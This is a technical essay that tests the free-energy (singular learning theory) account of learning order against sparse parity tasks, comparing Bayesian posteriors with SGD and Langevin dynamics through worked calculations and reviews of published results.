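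This weight stayed at zero up to a critical number of examples and then rose abruptly. At one of the lower noise levels, 100 examples were too few to produce the rise and 1,000 were enough. After the rise, only nine of the 512 units correlated strongly with the parity, and in those nine the weights on the four relevant bits were much larger than the weights on the other bits.

Göring and colleagues compared the networks with three theories of the posterior. In the simplest, the width is infinite, the hidden units keep their prior distribution and the weight of the parity rises smoothly. The second is a mean-field theory, in which each unit responds to the average output of all the others. To solve it, one guesses the average output, works out the distribution of a single unit given that guess, computes the average output from that distribution, and repeats until the two averages agree. Below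 the critical number of examples, the only stable solution is an average output of zero. Above it, that solution becomes unstable and the units turn towards the relevant bits.

The mean-field theory predicts roughly where learning begins, but its predicted error then falls much more slowly than the error of the trained networks. Göring and colleagues trace the difference to competition between units, which the theory leaves out because it gives every unit the same distribution. A unit that aligns slightly better with the target gets a larger gradient and grows. Its growth reduces the remaining error, which weakens the gradient for the other units, and weight decay then keeps them small.

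Their correction gives each input bit its own weight penalty. If the weights on a bit are large on average, its penalty falls, which lets them grow further. With this change the theory matched the position and sharpness of the jump. They also prove, for unlimited data, that the highest noise variance at which learning can begin shrinks like 1/√(dk) in the plain theory but like 1/√k in the corrected one. For d = 100, that is a difference of a factor of ten. The proof assumes that the weights on the relevant bits are already slightly larger than the others, so it covers only what happens after most of the search is over.

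The jump also differs from the crossing in the free energy formula, where n multiplies the loss, because Göring and colleagues keep β fixed while n varies. At the noise level above, β is 20,000 whether the network trains on 10 examples or 10,000. The ordinary posterior would have that β with 40,000 examples. Adding examples therefore only makes the training loss a better estimate of the true loss, without giving the data more weight against the prior.

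### Whether the chains reached equilibrium

The runs lasted up to 7.5 million steps, long enough for a blind search to try each of the 52,360 candidate parities more than a hundred times. That may well explain why an equilibrium theory works here, but the runs provide little evidence about parities with many more candidates.

The step sizes over a full run add up to about 6,800. By a rough estimate, at the noise level above, weight decay alone would need a total of about 570 to erase the starting values of the first-layer weights and about 20,000 to erase those of the output weights. The chains may still have reached equilibrium, because the data speed up the directions that affect the output, and the other directions start from the prior, which is already the right distribution for them. At the lowest noise level, both totals are a hundred times larger, and equilibrium there would need separate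 evidence.

The match between theory and experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that training samples from the posterior. To solve the corrected theory numerically, Göring and colleagues simulate 512 units with Langevin steps, starting from random weights and using the same schedule of step sizes as for the networks. If the networks got stuck, the simulated units could get stuck in the same way. All the runs in their list of settings start from random draws. A stronger test would also start some chains from a network that already computes the parity, and check whether they end up in the same place as the chains with random starts.

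We can't settle the question from the critical number of examples either. About 24 examples single out a four-bit parity on 35 bits, yet the networks did not find it with 100. A network of this size can fit 100 examples without computing the parity, so the posterior may put more weight on some other solution. Or the posterior may already favour the parity, and the chain has not found it.

### Few examples, exponentially many steps

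A proof that covers the whole training run shows how far apart the two costs can be. Suzuki, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning via mean-field Langevin dynamics*, study noisy gradient descent on a two-layer network whose output is the average of its hidden units. When there are very many units, training minimises

loss + (regularisation strength) × (divergence of the units' distribution from a bell curve)

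This has the same form as the free energy, with the distribution of a single unit in place of the posterior over whole networks. It is convex in that distribution, so it has a single minimum and training can't end in a wrong one. They prove that, for a parity of any fixed size k, a number of examples proportional to d is enough for a small classification error, and about d² examples give perfect classification with high probability.

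| | Examples | Hidden units | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and colleagues, small error | d | exponential in d | exponential in d |
| Suzuki and colleagues, perfect classification | d² | exponential in d | exponential in d |
| Kou and colleagues, modified SGD | d^(k−1) | depends only on k | logarithmic in d |

For d = 100 and k = 3, ignoring constants, the first row gives 100 examples and e^100 ≈ 10^43 steps, while the modified SGD in the last row uses 10,000 examples. Checking all 2^100 ≈ 10^30 subsets of the bits would take less time than the first row's 10^43 steps.

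The bound on training time is exponential in d because of the regularisation. A distribution of units that computes the parity has a divergence of order d from the Gaussian but improves the loss by only a constant, so the proof sets the regularisation strength to about 1/d. At that strength, the guaranteed speed of convergence, which depends on how easily noise moves a unit from one region to another, is exponentially small in d. Suzuki and colleagues halve the regularisation in rounds, which stops the time from growing exponentially with the required accuracy, but it still grows exponentially with d.

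The bound is an upper limit, and their experiment was much faster. Networks with 2,000 units learned two-bit parities on up to 150 bits in 10,000 steps. Accuracy rose above chance once n was proportional to d and became nearly perfect at about d². But a two-bit parity has leap 2, so ordinary SGD also finds it quickly. Suzuki and colleagues list as an open question whether plain noisy gradient descent can succeed with polynomial width and time. The query bound, which also covers noisy gradients, doesn't rule this out for fixed k.

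In later work, *How Structured Data Guides Feature Learning*, Nitanda and colleagues show that the method needs fewer examples and fewer units to learn a sparse parity when the inputs vary most along the relevant coordinates. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu (2025) extend this to general functions of a few directions in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*. They replace d in the exponent of the compute with an effective dimension, which is the total variance of the inputs divided by their average variance along the relevant directions. If 97 irrelevant inputs are ten times smaller than three relevant ones, the effective dimension is about 4 instead of 100. With fair coins, all inputs have the same variance, so the effective dimension is d and the compute stays exponential in d.

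They also prove that the continuous, infinitely wide version of training converges quickly if each unit's weights must stay on a sphere and the target meets certain conditions. These require the number of relevant directions to grow with d, which excludes a parity of fixed size. In *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026) find nearly the best possible error rates in the long-time limit for several functions of normally distributed inputs. They also find that units gather around the hidden directions when the noise is low.

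### Which region wins and how long the passage takes

Where a chain eventually spends most of its time and how long it takes to get there are separate questions. Suppose a chain starts in region A, and region C has a free energy 5 lower. In the long run the chain spends about 99.3% of its time in C, but to get there it has to cross region B between them, which has a higher free energy than A.

*The Franz–Parisi Criterion and Computational Trade-offs in High Dimensional Statistics* (Bandeira, El Alaoui and colleagues, 2022) connects such barriers to other evidence of computational hardness. The full version also bounds the waiting time. If the chain has settled in A, the probability that it enters B within t steps is at most t times the probability of B divided by the probability of A. This ratio is exp(−h), where h is the height of the barrier above A.

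| Height of the pass above A | Steps before an even chance of entering it, at least | Long-run share of C |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 11,000 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 240 million | 99.3% |
| 30 | 5.3 trillion | 99.3% |

The third column is constant because it depends only on the difference between A and C. Making C lower, say by 50 instead of 5, would not shorten the wait. For a run of 7.5 million steps, a pass of height 17 is enough to keep the chance of reaching C below one in three.

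Free energy combines loss and volume, so a free-energy barrier can arise in two ways. The loss may rise along the route, or the route may become so narrow that a random walk rarely enters it. Bandeira and colleagues note that the second kind of barrier can exist even when the loss falls all the way to the solution.

### The Franz-Parisi criterion

In the physics of glasses, the Franz-Parisi potential is the free energy as a function of distance from a reference state. In a statistical problem, the reference is the true answer, and the potential gives the posterior weight of all candidates that have a given overlap with it. The potential is hard to calculate for a particular dataset, so Bandeira and colleagues average over datasets before taking the logarithm.

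For a parity of three bits out of 100 we can do this by hand. Let noise flip one label in ten, let the prior treat all 161,700 candidates alike, and group them by the number of bits they share with the true parity:

| Bits shared | Candidates | Free energy, n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 147,440 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 13,968 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 291 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
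| 3 | 1 | 7.0 | −37.5 | −483 |

Only the last row depends on n, because every wrong candidate is uncorrelated with the labels. With ten examples, the true parity has less weight than the wrong candidates combined, but with 100 it has nearly all the weight. The increase from 0.1 to 6.3 is the same in both cases and comes entirely from the small number of candidates near the true parity.

Suppose a chain moves through the candidates by swapping one bit at a time, and all wrong candidates fit equally badly. The chain spends about one step in 556 at candidates with two correct bits, and from each of these, one of the 291 possible swaps leads to the truth. The search therefore takes about 556 · 291 ≈ 161,700 steps, about as many as trying every candidate, and using 1,000 examples instead of 100 doesn't make it faster. In a real dataset, some wrong candidates fit better than others by luck, and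 they can trap the chain and lengthen the search.

The criterion uses this kind of shape to predict how long it takes to detect whether a dataset contains a hidden signal or is pure noise. It measures how much the datasets produced by two possible signals have in common, and averages this over all pairs of signals except those with the most overlap. If the average stays bounded after leaving out about 1/q of the pairs, the criterion predicts that detection takes time of order q, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For one class of problems, in which Gaussian noise hides the signal, Bandeira and colleagues prove that this prediction agrees with limits on tests that use low-degree polynomials, and that a bounded average implies long waiting times for chains that move in small steps.

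Sparse parity lies outside that class but inside a second one, the planted sparse models. In these models, a hidden subset of the data's entries has an unusual joint distribution and the rest is independent noise. Any group of hidden entries must also have the same distribution under every hidden subset that contains it. For parities, the hidden entries are the relevant bits and the labels. The condition holds because, in any example, the label and fewer than k of the relevant bits are independent coin flips, and a complete set of k bits identifies the subset.

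For planted sparse models, Bandeira and colleagues prove one direction, that hardness by their criterion implies hardness for low-degree polynomials. In *An Optimized Franz-Parisi Criterion and its Equivalence with SQ Lower Bounds*, Chen, Misiakiewicz and colleagues (2025) choose which pairs to leave out to minimize the average, and show that the improved criterion is equivalent to statistical query lower bounds under an assumption that all planted sparse models satisfy. The waiting-time theorem doesn't carry over, because its proof uses the symmetry of Gaussian noise. Bandeira and colleagues leave an extension open.

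For parities, two different candidates contribute exactly 1 to the criterion's average, even if they share coordinates. Only pairs of identical candidates contribute more, and they make up one pair in 161,700. Without them, the average stays below 1 for any number of examples, so the predicted running time is about d^k.

The criterion's prediction is roughly right for noisy parities, as far as the known algorithms go, but wrong for noiseless ones. With 50 hidden bits out of 100, it predicts a time of about 10^29, while Gaussian elimination takes about a million operations. Bandeira and colleagues found other wrong predictions in simple discrete problems. Like the query bound, the criterion describes only methods that work from averages.

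### How far SGD is from the posterior

Ordinary SGD adds no artificial noise. Its randomness comes from the choice of examples, varies with the network's weights and, on noiseless labels, disappears once the network fits every example, so it has no fixed temperature. Nevertheless, SGD and Bayesian inference often seem to prefer the same solutions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared how often SGD arrives at a particular function with the Bayesian probability of that function given the training data, and found a strong correlation. The comparison covers only runs that fitted their training data, so it can't show how long a hard function takes to find, or how many runs would never find it.

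Earlier theory by Mandt, Hoffman and Blei linked SGD to Bayesian inference for losses shaped like a simple bowl, but neural network losses usually don't have that shape. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker instead model late training as diffusion through a porous material, like water through rock. The local learning coefficient λ describes how the pores fill space, and the spectral dimension describes how quickly SGD spreads through them. The theory predicts that the distance the weights travel grows with training time t as t^((spectral dimension)/(2λ)), whereas ordinary diffusion would give t^½.

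For a small language model trained on children's stories, the fitted power was 0.33, so training for a thousand times as many steps moves the weights about ten times as far, compared with 32 times for ordinary diffusion. For the image classifier ResNet-18, the power was 0.004, so a thousandfold longer run moves the weights only about 3% further. More training of the same kind won't bring such a network to whatever distribution it would have in the long run.

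If SGD reaches a local steady state, its distribution is proportional to exp(−loss/D), where the diffusion coefficient D depends on λ. Raising these probabilities to the power n·D and multiplying by the prior gives the Bayesian posterior. In Hennick and De Baerdemacker's interpretation, SGD concentrates more heavily than the posterior in certain regions because it can't reasonably reach the others.

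They tested this by training many small networks to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points, and used Langevin dynamics to approximate the posterior. SGD favoured one group of solutions more than the posterior did. After the correction the two distributions almost coincided, with a divergence of 0.009. But they chose the correction's length scale by comparing the predicted SGD distribution with the observed one, so part of the agreement comes from fitting.

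The theory also requires λ to be roughly constant in the region and a steady state to exist there. Both conditions can fail at a transition between solutions, which is when the order of learning is decided. Hennick and De Baerdemacker leave the question of how long SGD takes to equilibrate to future work.

### Long time and vanishing noise

The long-run behavior of Langevin dynamics depends on the order of two limits. If time goes to infinity at a fixed noise level, the chain samples from the posterior. Lowering the noise afterwards concentrates the posterior on the best solutions, wherever they lie. If the noise goes to zero first, the dynamics become plain gradient descent with weight decay, which moves downhill from its starting point and stays in the first valley it settles in, however long it runs.

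For a barrier in the loss, the waiting time grows roughly like exp(β × height). In the ordinary posterior β is n/2, so a rise of 0.1 in the mean squared error gives:

| Examples n | β × height | exp(β × height) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 22,000 |
| 400 | 20 | 490 million |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5 × 10^21 |

Here, more examples concentrate the posterior further but also slow the Markov chain meant to sample from it. A volume barrier, like the one around a sparse parity, grows with the input dimension d and the parity size k, but not with the number of examples n.

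The input dimension d adds a third limit. The merged-staircase theorem lets d go to infinity while the training time stays bounded, so it excludes some functions that SGD learns at any fixed d. Watanabe's formula takes its limits in yet another order. It fixes the network and its inputs, assumes that the posterior is exact at every n, and only then lets n grow.

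## Do these gaps refute the free-energy account?

Sparse parities seem to supply a short argument against the free-energy account of learning order:

1. The account predicts the order in which networks acquire structure from the loss and complexity of each solution.
2. A sparse parity is simple, because a few dozen examples single it out, and learning it removes a lot of loss.
3. Gradient descent finds it late, after structure that removes much less loss.
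4. Therefore the account is false.

The logic is sound, but "the account" covers claims of very different strength, "simple" can mean λ or the whole Bayesian cost, and "late" depends on the training procedure.

### Which learner the account describes

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, says the theory holds exactly for Bayesian learning but "not directly" for stochastic gradient descent. A prediction about networks trained by gradient descent therefore needs an extra assumption. Reading A needs none because it concerns only the posterior. Reading B needs a weak one, that a Bayesian transition underlies every sudden change in training. Reading C needs a strong one, that gradient descent follows the same order as Bayesian learning at comparable sample counts.

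Testing reading C requires converting training steps into examples. After S steps with batches of B, B · S examples have influenced the weights, so Elliott and colleagues, whose examples are recorded episodes of an agent's behaviour, set n = B · S and treat everything SGD has seen as the dataset. They draw only qualitative predictions from this. Carroll and colleagues also carry the formula over from dataset size to training time, and they assume that the lower-order terms of the competing solutions cancel. Neither the conversion nor the cancellation works for a sparse parity.

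### A target that the two learners acquire in opposite orders

We can see this on a target simple enough to work out by hand. The calculation is our own, not a published result. Let the input have d = 1,000 fair-coin bits and let the label be

y = x1x2x3 + 0.3x4 + noise

where the noise is a bell curve with variance 1. A Bayesian learner decides which monomials to include. Including a monomial with coefficient c lowers the mean squared error by c², and so lowers the loss L by c²/2 per example. The cost has two parts. The prior spreads its weight evenly over all monomials of a given size, which costs the logarithm of their number. The coefficient is one more parameter with λ = ½, which costs ½ log n. The learner includes a monomial once the gain exceeds the cost:

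- for the parity, 0.5 · n > 18.9 + ½ log n
- for the linear term, 0.045 · n > 6.9 + ½ log n

For online SGD, the simplified calculation for a single hidden unit gives d · T² steps. The weight on x4 grows at a constant rate of 0.3, so it takes T ≈ 3.2 to go from 0.03 to 1. The growth rate of each weight on the three parity bits depends on the other two weights, and they take T ≈ 31.

| | Parity x1x2x3 | Linear term 0.3x4 |
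|---|---|---|
| Gain per example | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Candidates | 166,167,000 | 1,000 |
| Log of that number | 18.9 | 6.9 |
| Bayesian learner includes it at | n ≈ 42 | n ≈ 213 |
| Online SGD finds it after | about 10^6 steps | about 10^4 steps |

The Bayesian learner finds the parity before the linear term, while SGD finds the linear term first. With a parity coefficient of 1, the orders differ whenever the linear coefficient is between roughly 0.03 and 0.6, so the result doesn't require finely tuned coefficients. Above that range both learners start with the linear term, and below it both start with the parity.

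The calculation's Bayesian learner picks monomials from a list and has no network, and its SGD figures set every constant to 1. Those figures could easily be wrong by a factor of 20 or 30, as they were for the simulations of Abbe and colleagues. The hundredfold gap between 10^4 and 10^6 would probably remain, since the error in those simulations was similar for both waits.

The figure of 42 is also a little too low. At 42 examples the true parity starts to beat a model with no monomials, but with this much noise some of the 166 million wrong triples fit the labels just as well by luck. Picking out one triple takes ln(166 million) ≈ 18.9 nats of information, and a sign plus unit noise carries at most about 0.34 nats about the sign, so at least 18.9 / 0.34 ≈ 56 examples are needed. The small linear term acts as additional noise and raises this to about 60, still far below 213.

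### The part of the cost that λ leaves out

At n = 42 the Bayesian learner's penalty for including the parity is 20.8, of which 18.9 is the logarithm of the number of candidates. This logarithm is part of the constant in Watanabe's formula, which the usual summary "n·L + λ log n" drops. Both monomials have λ = ½, so under the shortened formula the learner would include the parity from the first example and the linear term at about n = 41, whatever the value of d.

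The shortened formula can also get the order wrong. If the linear coefficient is 0.8, the shortened formula puts the parity first because the parity has the larger coefficient. With the constant included, the linear term enters at n ≈ 27, before the parity.

Increasing d to a million raises the Bayesian figures only to about 84 and 373, but the SGD estimates rise to about 10^12 and 10^7 steps. So the constant grows only logarithmically with d, while SGD's search time grows like a power of d. Adding the constant back corrects the description of the posterior, but the free energy still doesn't tell us how long SGD's search takes.

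In a real network, the complexity penalty may arise differently. Suppose the learner switches on whole units instead of choosing monomials, with a unit like the disjoint-PolyNet for the parity and an ordinary weighted sum for the linear term. Each unit has a weight on every input bit, and the data must determine nearly all of them, so λ is 499 for the parity unit and 500 for the linear one. The shortened formula then gives crossings at about 9,100 examples for the parity and 131,000 for the linear term. The parity still comes first, because the two units are almost equally complex and the parity removes eleven times as much loss. But now the dependence on d comes through λ, and the linear term arrives later in the posterior than under SGD. A narrower prior lowers both example counts by a factor of two or three but doesn't change their order.

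So the premise that a sparse parity is simple holds up, but the figure of "a few dozen examples" applies to a learner whose prior already favours functions that depend on few bits. A Bayesian network with broad priors on all its weights may need thousands.

### How much of the delay belongs to the procedure

The premise that gradient descent finds the parity late holds for plain online SGD with the squared loss and fair-coin inputs. Other procedures learn the same target faster. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob trained two-layer ReLU networks in batches of 32 on parities of two bits out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50. With their rescaled gradients, the networks typically generalised after a few passes over the data. Göring and colleagues found that adding a moderate amount of noise reduced the number of examples their networks needed to find the parity.

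Changing the optimiser changes the waiting time for a solution but not its free energy, provided that the network, the prior and the loss stay the same. Two optimisers can also learn the same pair of features in opposite orders, as the simplified Muon and gradient descent do on linear networks. Any account that computes the order of learning from the loss landscape alone therefore has a problem that goes beyond parities. On parities, the query bound still applies to all of these procedures.

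### Readings A and C

The gaps are not evidence against Reading A, because in the example above the posterior does what the full free energy predicts. No observation about SGD could be evidence against it, but it can still fail for other reasons, such as a formula that is inaccurate at realistic sample sizes.

Reading C fails because the example reverses the order it predicts. The sample counts disagree too. With one example per step, the conversion n = B · S predicts that SGD learns the parity at about step 60, but it takes about a million steps. One could try to save the reading by excluding targets with a leap above 1, or by allowing an unknown conversion between n and t. An unknown conversion doesn't help if it is the same for all features, because rescaling time can't reverse an order. If each feature has its own conversion, the conversions determine the waiting times and the free energy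 no longer predicts them.

A weaker version of reading C remains plausible, in which, among features that gradient descent can reach at similar speed, those with a better tradeoff between loss and complexity come first. The transformers of Carroll and colleagues fit this description in the runs that reached both the ridge regression and memorising solutions.

### What would refute reading B

In the example, SGD goes from a network that has learned nothing to one with only the linear term, and then to one with both terms. Reading B requires a Bayesian transition for each of these steps, and both transitions exist. The region "linear term only" overtakes "nothing" at n ≈ 213, and "both" overtakes "linear term only" at n ≈ 42. The second step in training therefore corresponds to the Bayesian transition at the smaller n. The example is still consistent with the hypothesis, which doesn't require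 the transitions to occur in the same order in n as in training.

The free-energy account survives only because Chen and colleagues also count local transitions, in which two regions swap places while a third may be more probable than both. In a global transition, the most probable region changes. At n = 213 the region "linear term only" holds about one part in 10^37 of the posterior, because the parity became worth including at a much smaller n. If the account required global transitions, this example would refute it, since the posterior never concentrates on the linear term alone.

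As Chen and colleagues point out, the free-energy curves of two solutions don't cross if the later one has lower loss, lower λ and a lower constant. The later solution then has lower free energy at every sample size. Observing a network settle on one solution for a while and then move to another that is lower in all three would therefore refute reading B.

Grokking and the stages in which λ falls are the obvious places to look for counterexamples. Hoogland and colleagues trained a regression transformer in which many normalisation-layer weights collapsed to zero while λ fell. They suspect that the collapse explains part of the fall, because the output no longer depends on many of the parameters. If the constant had also favoured the later solution, these stages would be counterexamples. Nobody knows whether it did, because the experiments measured λ but not the constants.

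The hypothesis is therefore hard to refute if an experimenter may choose the constants afterwards, because almost any change in training can then have an antecedent. For one transition in their toy model, Chen and colleagues find that including the constant moves the predicted sample size only from 327 to 380, but that network has six inputs. In the 1,000-bit example, including it moves the prediction for the linear term from 41 to 213. A fair test would have to measure the free energies of both regions directly, for instance by sampling each one at many noise levels.

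Another difficulty is that the free energy formula describes a region around a local minimum of the loss, while a plateau often lies near a saddle point, as it does for parities. Around a saddle there are always points with lower loss, so the region has no well-defined λ of its own. In the 1,000-bit example we avoided this by defining each region by the monomials the learner includes. For a real network, we would similarly have to define regions by what the network computes before asking whether a transition has an antecedent.

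### Does the leap picture tell the same story?

Chen and colleagues write that the staged loss curve of Abbe and colleagues (2023) "tells the same story" as their own, with simple solutions early in training and complex ones later. That curve came from a sum of four nested monomials of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits out of 100. We can put the same target to the Bayesian learner that picks monomials, again with unit noise:

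| Monomial | Bayesian learner includes it at | SGD finds it after roughly |
|---|---|---|
| z1 | n ≈ 12 | 10^2 steps |
| z1z2…z5 | n ≈ 40 | 10^6 steps |
| z1z2…z9 | n ≈ 61 | 10^6 steps |
| z1z2…z14 | n ≈ 81 | 10^8 steps |

The order is the same, so Chen and colleagues are right for this target. But the Bayesian figures span a factor of seven and the SGD figures a factor of a million. The two learners also follow this order for different reasons. A longer monomial is harder for the Bayesian learner because there are more monomials of that length. For SGD, only the bits that earlier monomials don't contain matter, and the order follows from how the monomials build on one another.

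The two explanations make different predictions when the shorter monomials are removed from the target. The Bayesian learner still includes the 14-bit monomial at about n = 81, because different monomials are uncorrelated. Under the leap conjecture, SGD would need about 10^26 steps instead of 10^8.

The history dependence of SGD is probably its deepest difference from Bayesian inference. The Bayesian posterior after n examples depends on which examples the learner has seen, but not on their order. For the target z1z2z3z4 + z5z6z7, the Bayesian learner includes the three-bit monomial at n ≈ 27 and the four-bit one at n ≈ 34. Adding z1z2 to the target changes neither figure, although it reverses the order in which SGD learns the two monomials.

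One can reply that a network's prior does not treat monomials independently. Once a network has units that compute z1z2, a solution that reuses them for z1z2z3z4 has fewer parameters left to fix, so its λ is lower than if it had to build everything separately. This makes the posterior depend on which features occur together in the target. The posterior still does not depend on training history, because a solution's free energy is the same whether training reached it through a useful intermediate step or would have to find it in a single jump.

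### Missing intermediate steps

An incremental learner needs each piece of the function to be small enough to find and to lower the loss once found. Staircases meet this condition, but parities don't, because a guess that includes only some of the relevant bits doesn't lower the loss.

On this view, the free energy does not predict learning order because it compares only the two ends of a route and has no term for the steps in between. A solution might have very low loss and low λ, yet gradient descent might still be unable to reach it. Networks that solve hard problems may also hold solutions that are more complex than the best one, because a route to them happened to exist. The runs of Merrill and colleagues are weak evidence of this, since none ended at the smallest possible network.

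Hidden progress in sparse-parity training shows that there is a route through the weights. But the loss barely reflects progress along it, and at the start its slope there is smaller than the noise in a batch. "No route" therefore means no route that a learner can follow efficiently from averages over examples.

### Where SGD and the posterior do agree

Parities show that SGD doesn't explore the whole space of weights as the posterior does. The posterior may still be a good guide to the region around the weights that training has reached, and much current work relies on this narrower idea. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) studies the network at each checkpoint of a training run by treating the weights around it as a "local Bayesian model". This approach doesn't depend on any claim about why training arrived at that checkpoint.

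Some theory supports the local picture. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies noisy gradient descent after it reaches the set of weights with the lowest loss. The noise then pulls the weights towards the more singular parts of that set, where more directions leave the loss nearly unchanged, and the pull grows without limit as the weights approach those parts.

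A loss of u²v² with two weights shows why. The loss is zero on both axes. If the weights sit on the u axis, at distance u from the origin, the noise can move v by about 1/u before the loss rises noticeably. This range is wider near the origin, so a random walk spends more time there, and its average drift towards the origin is proportional to 1/u. The drift is ten times as strong at u = 0.1 as at u = 1.

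This drift favours low λ, as the posterior does, but it acts only after the loss has reached its minimum, and it comes from noise that is equal in all directions, unlike the noise in SGD. The diffusion theory of *Almost Bayesian* covers ordinary SGD, but only late in training and not with adaptive optimisers. Neither result applies to a network that has not yet found the hidden bits. They make it reasonable to use λ to compare nearby solutions or to detect a change in a network's structure, but the order of distant transitions has to be worked out from the dynamics.

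### Limits of the formula itself

Even reading A depends on a formula that holds in the limit of many examples. Vaintrob (2025), in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts that the theory is correct in that limit but doubts that real networks come near it. One reason is that they have many parameters, so the formula's errors at a finite n can be very large. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee that the formula holds grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The 1,000-bit example is a mild case of this problem, because the term the formula drops is ten times as large as the one it keeps.

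Vaintrob's other objection is that the formula requires the flat directions to be exactly flat. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + 0.01w², where the second term comes from a small imperfection in the architecture. However small that term is, the true λ is ½, as for w², and not ¼, as for w⁴. But until n reaches about 10,000, the extra term has little effect and the free energy behaves as if λ were ¼. So ¼ is the better value to use at n = 1,000, and ½ is better at n = 1,000,000.

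Vaintrob thinks two cases suggest that this matters in practice. In one, a network is trained with Langevin noise to add modulo a prime, so its training approximates Bayesian inference. A mean-field theory predicts the network's free energy well. The leading term is a fixed amount per hidden unit, set by a distribution over weights. That amount is a numerical integral and need not be rational, whereas λ is always rational.

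The other case is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The singular theory needs a clear gap between large singular values (the strengths of the matrix's independent directions) and exact zeros, but the values often fall off slowly, like i^(−0.4) for the i-th largest. With 1,000 such values, the tenth and eleventh differ by only 4%, and the ten largest account for only 23% of the sum of squares. Vaintrob compares the exact Bayesian answer with the singular prediction for such a matrix and finds that even the predicted power law is wrong.

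The defence is that asymptotic formulas often work far below the range in which a proof guarantees them, which Vaintrob grants. Experiments have to show whether they do here. In a network with 18 parameters, the posterior sampled by Chen and colleagues switched from pentagons to hexagons, as predicted. Vaintrob also values experiments that use estimates of λ, and regards them as measuring a thermodynamic quantity, like a heat capacity, that remains meaningful when the singular formula fails. On that view, a jump in the estimate during training is informative even if n·L + λ log n can't predict when the jump will happen.

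### Are parities common in natural data?

If natural data consist mostly of staircases, the failure of reading C may matter little in practice, because the order in which networks learn would often match the posterior's order. If the data contain many parity-like patterns, the free energy will be a poor guide to what networks learn.

The language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained on ordinary text seems to have learned much as networks learn staircase functions. It learned token pairs first, then longer phrases, and then built the circuit that continues repeated patterns. In that circuit, the attention heads that look at the previous token formed before the heads that continue the pattern, which rely on them. Each stage lowered the loss and supplied a part for the next. Hoogland and colleagues saw similar stages with other random seeds, but the model had only two layers, and they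 don't claim that other networks develop in the same way.

The same run also contains something like hidden progress. During the second stage, the heads that would later form the pattern-continuing circuit began to write to and read from a shared part of the network's internal state, before the circuit was visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns. This resembles a product of two parts that helps only when both are in place, a leap of perhaps two, which gradient descent can learn, though slowly.

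Natural inputs such as words, pixels and notes are also unevenly distributed and correlated with one another, and a bias in the inputs is enough to turn a parity into a merged staircase. A pattern that would be a pure parity on random bits will usually have some correlation with shorter combinations of real features.

However, some ordinary data do contain exact parity-like rules. The last digit of a thirteen-digit ISBN is a check digit, fixed by a weighted sum of the other twelve modulo 10. If even one of the twelve is unknown and equally likely to take any value, the rest give no information about the check digit. Encrypted text is even harder to learn. If standard assumptions in cryptography hold, no polynomial-time procedure, including SGD, can learn a keyed pseudorandom function from its outputs. A Bayesian learner with unlimited time could identify a 128-bit key from little more than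 128 one-bit labels. Human reasoning may provide less artificial cases, when someone works through several steps and writes down only the result. A model that sees the result but none of the steps has to learn something close to a parity.

These rules might make up a small part of the loss, but it is hard to tell because looking inside trained networks creates a selection effect. Researchers find structure that gradient descent managed to learn, which by definition had an accessible route. A parity that the network missed leaves no circuit to discover, and in the loss it looks the same as random noise. So the staircases found in trained language models show that natural data contain many staircases, but they are weak evidence about how much other structure the data contain.

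Unlike a fixed list of labelled examples, text can also include the missing steps. A web page that explains how to compute an ISBN check digit, with worked examples, turns one hard parity into a series of easy additions. A language model can learn the rule from this explanation, although it would hardly ever find it from the numbers alone. How parity-like a pattern is for a network therefore depends on what else is in the training data. One could estimate the share by adding worked steps to part of a corpus and measuring how much faster the loss on the final answers falls.
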